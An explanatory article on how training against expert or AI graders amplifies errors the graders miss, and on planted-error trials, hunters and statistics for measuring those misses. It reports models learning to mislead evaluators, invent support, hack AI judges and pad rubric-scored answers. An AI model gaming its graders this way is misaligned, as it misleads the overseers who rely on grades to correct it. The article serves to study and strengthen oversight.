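# Defending expert grading of AI work against errors that experts miss

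## How training against expert graders favours the errors they miss

In expert grading, people qualified in a field judge whether an AI system's answers are correct or good. A doctor might grade advice about a drug interaction, and a mathematician might grade a proof. AI developers use these grades to test finished models and to train new ones, because much professional work has no answer key that a program could check against.

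Training on verdicts usually means reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer collects a model's answers to many questions, and people grade each answer or pick the better of two. Training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so the developer next trains a second model, the reward model, to predict how the graders would judge an answer. The language model then answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A developer can also skip this last stage and use best-of-N selection, which means generating many answers to the same question and keeping the one with the highest score. Both procedures optimise the answers for a higher grade.

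The graders are the training algorithm's only source of information about which answers are correct, so it treats a wrong answer they accept exactly like a right one. Experts accept some wrong answers even when nobody has optimised the answers for their approval. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, experts agreed less with a planted error than with a correct AI output 77% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

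### The selection argument

The false-pass rate is the share of wrong answers that graders accept, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct answers that they reject. Neither rate shows which errors get through. Graders have blind spots, which are kinds of error they accept much more often than others. For example, a reviewer may catch every algebra slip in a proof but miss a gap in its hardest step. This matters because AI proofs tend to gloss over the hardest steps, as mathematicians found in First Proof, a trial of AI systems on research problems.

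Suppose a model produces 1,000 wrong answers. Of these, 900 contain ordinary errors, and experts pass 5% of them. The other 100 contain errors in the experts' blind spot, and experts pass 60% of them. The experts therefore pass 45 answers with ordinary errors and 60 with blind-spot errors, for a false-pass rate of 10.5%. Blind-spot errors occur in 10% of the wrong answers but in 57% of the wrong answers that pass.

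Now the developer trains the model on the answers the experts accepted, and its next 1,000 wrong answers have the same mix of errors as the accepted wrong answers, with 571 blind-spot errors and 429 ordinary ones. The experts are as careful as before and still pass 60% of blind-spot errors and 5% of ordinary ones, but they now accept 364 of the wrong answers, a false-pass rate of about 36%. After another round of this training, 94% of the wrong answers are blind-spot errors and the false-pass rate reaches about 57%. It cannot exceed 60%, because the experts still catch 40% of blind-spot errors.

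This effect comes from the ratio between the two pass rates. Each round multiplies the odds that an error is a blind-spot error by 60/5, or twelve. Rarity therefore offers little protection, because a blind spot that starts at 1% of the errors reaches any given share only about one round later than one that starts at 10%.

Best-of-N selection produces the same drift without training. When a question is so hard that all sixteen sampled answers are wrong, selection keeps one that an expert accepts, if there is one. A second expert with the same habits would accept the chosen answer about 32% of the time, three times the rate for an unselected one.

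Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved the general rule. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any trait an answer can have. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the shares of answers with and without the trait before optimisation, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of optimisation. For the standard training objective, which trades reward against distance from the original model, the trait's share changes by

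$$\frac{p_1\,p_0\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over answers with and without the trait, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. One round of copying in the example amounts to putting the pass rate in place of $e^{\beta r}$. The formula then gives 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.60 − 0.05) / 0.105, or 0.47, which lifts the blind-spot share from 10% to 57%, as before. If the model never makes the error to begin with, $p_1$ is zero and nothing happens. Optimisation amplifies a bias in the grading; it does not create one.

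The example relies on some strong assumptions. It holds the pass rates fixed, although experts who notice a recurring trick would presumably start to catch it. It treats the model as carrying the accepted mix over to new questions, which turns out to be only partly true. It also leaves out correct answers, which change the result considerably.

If the example also includes 1,000 correct answers, experts pass 90% of them, and the model copies the whole accepted mix, wrong answers drop from half of the output to about 10% after one round and under 5% after two. The model has improved, but almost entirely by making fewer ordinary errors. These have nearly vanished, while blind-spot errors have fallen only from 5% of all answers to a little over 4%. Accuracy and the false-pass rate can therefore rise in the same run. Where the model cannot find the right answer at all, no correct answers offset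 the shift towards blind-spot errors, and the original example applies in full.

### Why the measurement has to come after optimisation

A defence should lower the false-pass rate on optimised answers, which are those the model gives once it has adapted to the grading. The gap closed is the relative fall in that rate. If the rate would be 57% without the defence and is 25% with it, the defence has closed 56% of the gap. Anyone who reports this figure must also report the false-rejection rate, because graders who reject everything are useless but still close the whole gap.

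Measuring defences on ordinary answers instead can rank them in the wrong order. The table shows two improvements applied to the example, each followed by two rounds of copying under the improved grading.

| Change to the grading | False-pass rate before optimisation | False-pass rate after two rounds | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 57% | – |
| Experts pass 1% of ordinary errors instead of 5% | 6.9% | 60% | None (slightly worse) |
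| Experts pass 30% of blind-spot errors instead of 60% | 7.5% | 25% | 56% |

On answers that have not been optimised against the graders, taking extra care over ordinary errors seems to help more than looking for the errors experts miss. After optimisation, that extra care makes no difference, because the model has stopped making ordinary errors. A comparison of the two therefore has to use optimised answers. It also has to use new verdicts, because the verdicts used to select an answer will always be favourable to it.

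### What human graders have shown

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) reports the main experiment with human graders. The paper distinguishes between an answer's actual correctness, the judgement of a person short of time, and the reward used in training, which only imitates that judgement. Earlier work had shown models exploiting the imitation, and Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether real people would be misled by the same answers.

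They chose two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, the model saw a question about a long passage, picked one of two options and argued for it. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had 3 minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, from the APPS benchmark, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had 10 minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged answers to 250 questions from the model before and after training, without knowing which version had written each answer.

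For the reading task, the team trained against two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on this kind of argument. The other learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. The team had too few human verdicts on programming to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that evaluators also relied on a few simple tests.

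| Task and training reward | Wrong verdicts by evaluators, before and after | False-pass rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, while approval by the evaluators rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The false-pass rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise in those rates. Evaluator laziness cannot explain it either, because evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. In one case, a trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3%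 for the untrained model's program. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the false-pass rate rose much less.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) tried to build on the code behind that result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026), they reported that the training program had cut off most of each story. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and for roughly 86 to 88% of the examples the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could score how plausible the argument sounded but not whether it was true. In their own reproduction, the trained model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time and to invent support for it. The programming task had a milder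 version of the fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model with room for it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original run it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories off again in the newer setup, accuracy hardly rose above chance, but the reward hacking (a rising reward without better performance on the intended task) did not return. So the missing text explains why the model failed to learn, and something else in the old setup helped to make it deceptive.

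They did not repeat the human study or re-examine the other two settings. Wen and colleagues told them that the information was left out deliberately, because people with three minutes cannot check a long text either. That is a fair description of some grading operations but a poor one of expert grading done with the documents at hand. The published paper had not mentioned the decision to leave the information out.

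The finding that people passed more of the trained models' wrong answers still stands. For the reading task, though, the training left the model little to learn except persuasion, so the size of the effect is little guide to what a sounder pipeline would produce. The programming result is less affected, and nobody seems to have rerun it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds weaker support, because its ratings measured satisfaction rather than correctness. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers earned the top satisfaction rating, a large rise, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language became more common in a simulated marketplace.

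The shift towards errors that a particular group of experts misses therefore follows from the selection argument, not from direct measurement with experts. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that trains a model on the verdicts of qualified specialists and counts its wrong answers of each kind before and after training. Wen and colleagues measured a rise in the false-pass rate among capable non-specialists, but they did not compare the mix of errors before and after training in this way or vary the evaluators' skill.

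### What AI judges add

Researchers have run the experiment many times with AI judges, language models that grade in place of people. They are cheap to use, and on school mathematics a hidden answer key can reveal every wrong answer they accept.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on its own verdicts about its answers. The judge's false-pass rate rose from 0.65 to 0.91 while the model's accuracy stayed at about 0.20. A control that rewarded matches with the answer key showed no inflation, so training on the judge's verdicts caused the rise. Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. When the model could reason and got most answers right, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy was about 0.1, compared with 0.74 without reasoning. This fits the calculation with correct answers above, where the damage is worst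 when the model is mostly wrong.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested twelve pairings of small models with judges of different quality. One model raised the false-pass rate, the share of wrong answers that a judge passes, from 0.16 to 0.47 against the best judge and from 0.27 to 0.86 against a weaker one. Judges that were better at separating right from wrong at the start were generally fooled less by the end, but even the best then passed about half of the wrong answers. The answers that fooled the judges were fluent solutions containing a mistake. In one, every step is right until the last sum, where 5 + 8 + 28 is given as 31 instead of 41.

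In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether the mix of errors shifts, as the example predicts, when an AI judge scores answers against a written checklist, or rubric. They asked three stronger AI judges whether a model deserved the checklist credits it had newly won. With a weak judge in training, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, but the types of failure stayed in nearly the same proportions throughout. This does not strictly contradict the example, because Mahmoud and colleagues sorted only errors that the training judge had already accepted. If the judge accepts those types about equally often, selection will increase them at about the same rate. Still, the result is a reason not to expect one type of error to dominate.

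In medicine, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closest to using expert standards. Training a model against a checklist raised its checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the words "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. An AI judge applied those criteria, so this was not a test with experts either. Part of the problem was also that points were simply added up, which let the model make up for a missed emergency with easy extra advice.

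The most careful test of the assumption that accepted errors spread to new questions is *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, November 2026). Across 814 training runs, AI judges or other graders rewarded models for how they answered short factual questions, where the models could also say "I don't know". On the training questions, a judge accepted its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so only 9% of the effect carried over. The model had memorised each rewarded mistake for its own question.

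This counts against the example, but perhaps only for isolated facts. In Wang's mathematics experiments, the judges also came to accept more of the models' answers to problems outside the training set, without a matching gain in accuracy. This is likely because a worked solution has a style that a model can carry over to new problems. Similarly, Yue and Vance found that when a grader rewarded long answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This suggests that the dangerous blind spots in expert grading are those a model can recognise from the question or from the form of its own answer, such as a confident summary in place of the hard step. Scattered, unrelated factual errors should do less harm.

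Yue and Vance use "blind spot" differently, to mean a kind of question on which a judge rejects correct answers. They changed only the verdicts on twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, from accepted to rejected. The share of such capitals that the model refused to give on new questions rose from 5% to 90%, although it retained knowledge of nearly all of them. Accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal the loss. A defence that makes expert graders stricter can do this kind of damage even when its false-pass rate is very low, and an average false-rejection rate may also hide the damage unless someone breaks it down by kind of question.

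## Measuring how many wrong answers experts accept

To measure the false-pass rate, the share of wrong answers that experts accept, someone has to know beforehand which answers are wrong. Grading records alone are not enough, because an accepted wrong answer looks the same in them as an accepted correct one. In a planted-error trial, the organiser puts known mistakes into some answers, has experts grade these among their normal work, and counts how many they pass.

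### Running a planted-error trial

The organiser begins by listing the kinds of error to test. Radiology is a model for this because hospitals keep the scans, so colleagues can check old reports against them. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) describes a classification of 1,269 errors that doctors at a US Army medical centre reviewed over eight years. In 42% of cases, the radiologist did not report an abnormality that was visible on the scan. The radiologist found one abnormality and stopped looking for others in 22% of cases, attributed an abnormality to the wrong cause in 9%, and missed something outside the area of interest in 7%.

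A list like this can contain only errors that somebody eventually noticed. For AI answers, it also goes out of date as training changes the model's mistakes. The organiser should therefore also collect errors from optimised answers, for example by having a few specialists spend far longer on a sample than graders normally can.

Specialists then write several examples of each kind, plausible enough that the model could have produced them. Another specialist should confirm that each one is an error. This screening can make a trial too easy. *EduPanel*, for example, altered 34 of the scores that an AI judge had given to teaching videos and later threw out 8 of the alterations as invalid. It excluded scores on which the experts had no clear consensus, which is sensible, but also errors that a grader could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video. Missing knowledge is a likely cause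 of blind spots, so a trial of expert grading should keep such errors.

Planted answers must not stand out. Graders can be told that some answers are tests, but not which ones. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) points out that people tend to miss rare things even when they expect them, so planted errors should be about as rare as real ones. A trial in which half the answers are wrong will probably make the graders look better than they are. If specialists rewrite the wrong answers, they should also make harmless changes to the correct ones, or graders may learn to spot the editing instead of the error. The organiser must keep verdicts on planted answers out of the training data, because every missed error would reward the AI for a mistake.

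The results should report the false-rejection rate, which is the share of correct answers in the trial that experts rejected, alongside the misses. They should also list severity in a separate column, since passing a dangerous dose matters more than passing a clumsy sentence. For medical journals, Del Mar and Hoffmann (2015), in *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, define major flaws as those that authors must resolve before a journal can consider publication, and minor flaws as those they may leave alone. In grading, a major error would be one that makes the answer wrong or unsafe to act on.

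The organiser should report misses separately for each kind of error, because a pooled figure depends heavily on which errors went into the trial. The experts in the earlier example pass 5% of ordinary errors and 60% of blind-spot errors, so a trial with equal numbers of both would give a false-pass rate of 32.5%. The same experts pass 10.5% of the model's wrong answers before optimisation and 57% after two rounds. Readers can work out all three figures from the two separate rates, but they can't recover those rates from one pooled figure.

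Each rate also needs an interval. If experts miss none of $n$ planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. For 60 errors this comes to about 5%. If those 60 errors cover ten different kinds, however, there are only six of each, and the experts could still be missing 39% of any one kind. Bringing the limit down to 5% for every kind would take 600 errors. Asking more people to grade the same few errors is a poor substitute. *EduPanel* had 312 verdicts on planted errors, but these came from 12 experts judging the same 26 errors in 12 videos. Its team therefore calculated intervals by resampling whole videos, which avoids treating the verdicts as 312 independent tests.

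### What trials with experts have found

The largest of these trials tested peer reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers. On average the reviewers reported 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, so they missed about 70%. They reported only about one in five of the minor errors, according to Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*. They most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in how a study assigns patients to treatments. They were especially poor at noticing errors about the study's context.

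Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned some reviewers to a face-to-face course and others to a self-taught package, and both kinds of training had only small effects. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

Reviewers differed widely. On the first paper, the number of errors each one reported had a standard deviation of 1.9. If every reviewer had been equally likely to report any given error, and had caught each error independently of the others, the standard deviation would have been at most 1.4. Some reviewers were therefore much better than others, or at least wrote down much more.

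Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor who had been a reviewer in a study of this type, said in *Times Higher Education* that she had sent a quick paragraph, enough to get the paper rejected, and gone back to her own work. She was sure many others had done the same. If so, a count of reported errors would understate what reviewers noticed. This is a fair objection to the 70% figure, but it applies mainly to reviewers who recommended rejection. Those who did not had less reason to stop early, yet they reported fewer errors. Fewer than 40% of them mentioned the biased randomisation, compared with over 60% of those who recommended rejection.

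The number of errors in each paper matters even more when applying the result to grading. A reviewer needs only one serious error to reject a paper, and most of these reviewers recommended rejection. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of catching each of nine errors independently, the chance of missing all nine is about 5%, compared with 71% if the paper has a single error. An AI answer may well contain just one serious mistake, so a trial should normally plant one error per answer and count the verdicts on whole answers.

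PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in *npj Digital Medicine*. The researchers gave 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI, to 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics. The physicians could edit a draft before "sending" it. Four drafts contained errors, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

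At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and on average they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only five dealt with the ketoacidosis. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unchanged, so several physicians must have edited a draft without correcting the error. An edit is therefore poor evidence that someone has checked the content. The physicians' confidence was not a useful warning sign either, since 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

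With only 20 physicians, a miss rate of 65% on one error has a confidence interval of roughly 43% to 82%, and four errors are too few to represent medical errors in general. The physicians were also answering patients, a job that encourages people to trust drafts that are usually right. Biro and colleagues suggested that the high share of good drafts had made the physicians less vigilant. Expert graders could also become less vigilant once a model answers most questions correctly.

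*EduPanel* measured both misses and false alarms. Its 12 experts had teaching experience but were not necessarily specialists in the subjects of the videos. They scored every video on their own, then rated how far they agreed with each of the AI judge's scores. The team had moved 26 of those scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught larger errors more often, with 29% caught at two points out and 55% at four.

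The experts changed their own scores in only 21% of cases after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. The paper takes this to mean that experts often recognise bad output without acting on it. However, the experts had given their own scores before they saw the AI's, so an expert who disagreed with a planted score was right to leave their own unchanged.

A trial has to record whatever action decides the grade in practice. If the AI's verdict stands unless an expert overrules it, an expert who has doubts but does nothing lets the error through. If training uses a pass or fail verdict, the trial should count passes and fails, and count an error as missed when an expert doubts a wrong answer but still passes it.

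### Errors that graders do not expect

A peer reviewer knows that randomisation can be biased, and a physician knows that a draft can contain bad advice, so both have a reason to look for these errors. People are much worse at noticing things they have no reason to look for. Psychologists use the term inattentional blindness for failing to notice something unexpected but fully visible while concentrating on another task.

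Hults and colleagues describe the best-known medical example. Researchers asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of chest scans for nodules, small growths in the lung. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last set. Twenty radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

Radiologists have no medical reason to look for gorillas, but they also miss real abnormalities when they are searching for something else. In another experiment in the same review, 33 of 50 radiologists searching for lung nodules failed to report a large breast mass in the scan. In a study of scans from 60 patients, neuroradiologists doing routine readings missed known lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. Most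 of the missed lesions were apparently visible to a reader who was looking for them.

Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, found the same problem in written text, which is closer to most grading of AI answers. They gave 90 physicians four radiology reports and three minutes for each. They had inserted either a sentence about a normal eye examination or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who* into the middle of a passage about the patient's bones. Three quarters of the physicians given the quotation pointed it out, but only 22% of those given the eye examination did. Some may have noticed the sentence without mentioning it. Still, the difference is a good reason to make planted errors sound like the rest of the answer, because absurd ones would make the graders seem far too reliable.

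Unexpected errors are also hard to test repeatedly. A grader who has found one, or heard about one from a colleague, will start looking for more. Hults and colleagues therefore count only the first surprise as a test of inattentional blindness. A trial with 20 graders gives at most 20 observations of an unexpected error, however many errors it contains. Even if all 20 graders caught their first unexpected error, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%.

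An organiser who wants to test a new kind of error should give it to many graders at once, before they can talk to each other, and report results from their first encounter with it separately from later ones. Regular tests may well keep graders alert to the kinds of error the tests contain, but give much less assurance that graders will catch mistakes they have never seen before from a newly trained model.

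Whether experts are better or worse than others at noticing the unexpected seems to depend on what it is.

| Task and unexpected item | More expert people who noticed | Less expert people who noticed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated traffic stop, gun on the dashboard | 67% of experienced police officers | 42% of police trainees | Hults and colleagues |
| Lung scans, gorilla | 17% of 24 radiologists | 0% of 25 people without medical training | Hults and colleagues |
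| Video of a cardiac arrest, disconnected oxygen supply | 30% of 43 experts | 20% of 56 people with basic or no training | Hults and colleagues |
| Written radiology reports, out-of-place sentence | 61% of 28 senior physicians | 43% of 60 residents | Kates and colleagues |
| Chest X-ray, gorilla | 4% of 547 anaesthetists | 7% of 152 residents | Hults and colleagues |
| Video of an operation, patient's head moving | 42% of 31 anaesthetists | 83% of 46 medical students | Hults and colleagues |
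| Fingerprints, small gorilla | 30% of 20 analysts | 20% of 20 novices | Fingerprint study, below |
| Fingerprints, large gorilla | 10% of 20 analysts | 45% of 20 novices | Fingerprint study, below |

Most of these groups are small, and several of the differences could be due to chance. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023), the fingerprint study, offers the clearest explanation of how expertise could hurt. The researchers blended the large gorilla into a fingerprint as a patch of thicker ridges, and analysts learn to ignore ridge thickness because it changes with the pressure of the finger. The analysts got 93% of their comparisons right, against 69% for novices, and spent about twice as long on the print with the gorilla. The difference between the two groups in noticing the gorilla is significant only if the count includes people who mentioned it when asked about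 it afterwards.

Police officers, by contrast, learn to look for guns. The most likely reading of the table is that expertise helps people notice what they were trained to look for and can make them overlook what they were trained to disregard. Specialists who grade AI answers may then be most likely to miss errors in routine passages they have learned to skim, such as a standard definition or a unit conversion.

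Choosing smarter graders is unlikely to solve this. Hults and colleagues cite an analysis of 38 articles in which standard measures of cognitive ability hardly predicted who would notice something unexpected. They suggest adding a review by people with different expectations or goals, which is one argument for mixed panels.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Planted errors can also help estimate how many of the model's own errors the experts missed. Suppose an organiser plants 20 errors in a batch of answers, and the experts find 12 of them, along with 30 errors the model made itself. They have caught 60% of the planted errors. If the model's own errors are equally hard to find, the 30 they found are also about 60% of the total, so the model made about 50 errors and the experts missed about 20 of them.

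This method is called error seeding, and it is imprecise in small trials. Finding 12 of 20 seeded errors is compatible with a true catch rate between 39% and 78%, so the batch could still contain as few as 8 natural errors or as many as 48.

Another method needs no planted errors, only two experts who read the same answers without conferring. Ecologists use the same calculation, known as capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Say the first reader finds 24 errors and the second finds 20, with 12 in common. The second reader has found 12 of the first reader's 24 errors, or half of them. If that is also the second reader's catch rate for errors in general, the 20 errors found must be half of the total, which makes 40. In symbols,

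$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{24\times 20}{12}=40,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers each reader found and $m$ is the number that both found. Together the readers found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different errors, so about 8 remain.

Both methods fail when the graders share a blind spot. Suppose the answers in the seeding example also contain 40 errors of a kind that none of the experts can recognise and that the organiser did not think to plant. The experts still find 12 planted errors and 30 natural ones, so the estimate is still 50, but there are 90 natural errors, and 60 remain undetected instead of 20. If the answers in the two-reader example also contain 40 more errors that neither reader can recognise, the counts of 24, 20 and 12 do not change. The estimate stays at 40 when the true total is 80, and 48 errors remain undetected instead of 8.

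The problem does not disappear if the readers catch a few of the difficult errors. Suppose each has an independent 10% chance of catching any of the extra 40. The first reader now finds 28 errors on average, the second finds 24, and they have 12.4 in common. The estimate rises to about 54, still far below 80. In general, if $a$ and $b$ are the two readers' chances of catching a given error, the estimate will be close to

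$$N\times\frac{\bar a\,\bar b}{\bar a\,\bar b+\operatorname{cov}(a,b)},$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are their averages over all $N$ errors. The covariance is positive when errors that are hard for one reader also tend to be hard for the other, and this makes the estimate too low. Readers who specialise in different kinds of error can have a negative covariance. They find few errors in common, so the estimate comes out too high, even though between them they may have found nearly everything.

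With seeding, the estimate equals the true number of errors multiplied by the catch rate for natural errors and divided by the catch rate for planted ones. Optimisation lowers the first rate relative to the second, so the estimate falls. In the earlier example, the experts catch 432 of the model's 1,000 wrong answers after two rounds of training. If the organiser plants errors in the proportions that were typical before training, the experts catch 89.5% of them. The estimate is then about 483 wrong answers in total, which implies that the experts missed only about 50, when they actually missed 568. Planting errors taken from the trained model's own answers would avoid most of this mistake, if someone can find those errors.

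Two experts reading the same 1,000 answers could do much better or slightly worse, depending on why experts accept 60% of blind-spot errors. If each expert has a separate 40% chance of catching each one, the two-reader estimate is about 918, reasonably close to the truth. But if all experts catch the same 40%, the estimate is only about 435. The two readers would agree on almost everything and conclude they had found nearly all the errors, even though 565 remained.

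A planted-error trial can help tell these situations apart if several experts grade each error. In the trial with AI-drafted messages, one physician corrected all four faulty drafts, so at least one member of the group could catch each error. *EduPanel* reports a less reassuring case, involving an error that nobody had planted. One of its biology videos said that cells copy their DNA in prophase I, an early stage of the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but they do so before division begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video independently, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge flagged the mistake, which comparing the experts' judgments would not have revealed.

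Later events sometimes reveal errors that a second reader would miss. Brady cites a study in which reviewers examined earlier mammograms from women whose breast cancer had since shown up on a mammogram. Reviewers who did not know about the diagnosis found signs of cancer in 41% of the earlier images, while those who knew found them in 75%. Some of that difference may be hindsight, since people who know the outcome can read too much into a faint shadow. Even so, an estimate based only on reviewers who did not know would probably have missed many of the visible cancers.

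According to Brady, a commonly accepted definition of a radiologist's error is an interpretation that departs substantially from the consensus of other radiologists, so a mistake that they would all make does not count as an error. An organiser who uses expert consensus to decide which answers are wrong will also miss shared mistakes, and should treat both estimates as minimums unless there is other evidence of correctness, such as a laboratory result or the patient's later diagnosis.

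## Experts and models that hunt for errors

A planted-error trial can only test for the kinds of error its organiser thought to include. To find other kinds, the organiser can pay people or train models to search for errors that the graders accept.

### Planters, hunters and a referee

This needs three roles besides the ordinary graders. Planters are specialists who alter correct answers to make them wrong, aiming to get them past the graders. They record each error before anyone grades the answer and earn a bonus if it passes. Hunters are a separate team who search answers the graders have accepted, some from planters and some straight from the model, and earn a bounty for every real error. A referee, whose pay doesn't depend on the outcome, decides whether a planter's change really makes the answer wrong and whether a hunter has found an error or only something they would have phrased differently.

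When the referee confirms a new kind of error, the organiser adds several examples of it to the graders' training. The planters then write new examples for the next trial, since graders may remember the old ones. That trial also tests whether the training worked. It may not have, since training courses for the *BMJ*'s peer reviewers had only small effects.

Hunters should be given answers that the graders have accepted. In the running example, most wrong answers contain ordinary errors, which the graders usually catch, but more than half of the wrong answers that pass contain blind-spot errors. Hunters also need some advantage over the graders, such as more time, access to the original data or a different speciality. Otherwise they will probably accept the same answers for the same reasons.

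### Pay rules and false alarms

Bounties encourage hunters to report weak suspicions. Suppose a confirmed error earns a hunter $B$ and a rejected claim costs them $C$. If the hunter thinks a suspicion has a probability $q$ of being right, reporting it pays on average when

$$qB>(1-q)C,\quad\text{or}\quad q>\frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If hunters pay nothing for rejected claims, they have reason to report every suspicion, and the referee has to check them all. With a bounty of $100 and a charge of $25 for each rejected claim, hunters should report anything they think is at least 20% likely to be an error. If the charge equals the bounty, the threshold rises to 50%. A higher threshold saves the referee time, but it discourages reports of subtle errors, which hunters are often unsure about and which graders are most likely to have missed. A small charge therefore seems better than a large one.

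People who are paid only for finding errors earn nothing for carefully reading a correct answer, so it makes sense to pay them for their time as well as for the errors they find. ERROR, a programme that began at the University of Bern in 2024, pays reviewers a fee for checking a published scientific paper and a bonus that depends on how serious the errors are.

The bounty should probably be highest for the first example of a new kind of error and fall with each repeat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* offers some support for unequal pay. People searching for targets on a screen found rare ones faster and more accurately with unequal rewards than with equal ones. But how often a target appeared affected their performance more than the reward did.

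Planters could also cheat by telling a hunter where an error is and sharing the bounty, or by presenting disputed conventions as errors. The organiser can keep the two teams apart and pay planters only when the referee agrees that the answer is wrong.

Graders who have just learned about a new kind of error may start to see it where it isn't. For every planted error, the trial should include a correct answer that resembles it, such as a proof that skips a step that really is trivial. The false-rejection rate that matters most here is the share of these correct answers that graders reject.

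### Why searchers miss rare errors

As a model improves, its wrong answers become rarer, and people are worse at finding rare things even when they are looking for them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiments, published by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

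The effect occurs in experts' routine work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancers still made up only about 1% of the cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, so half the cases showed cancer, and they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed during routine work.

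The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, so rarity was not the only difference between the sessions. But Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated when the patients seemed real. A grader who misses 12% of errors in a trial where half the answers are wrong might miss 30% in normal work.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The effect did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026)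 favours inattention as the main explanation. If reluctance is the cause in grading, experts who rarely see a wrong answer would become less willing to mark doubtful answers wrong.

It is hard to make people notice rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and it also increased false alarms.

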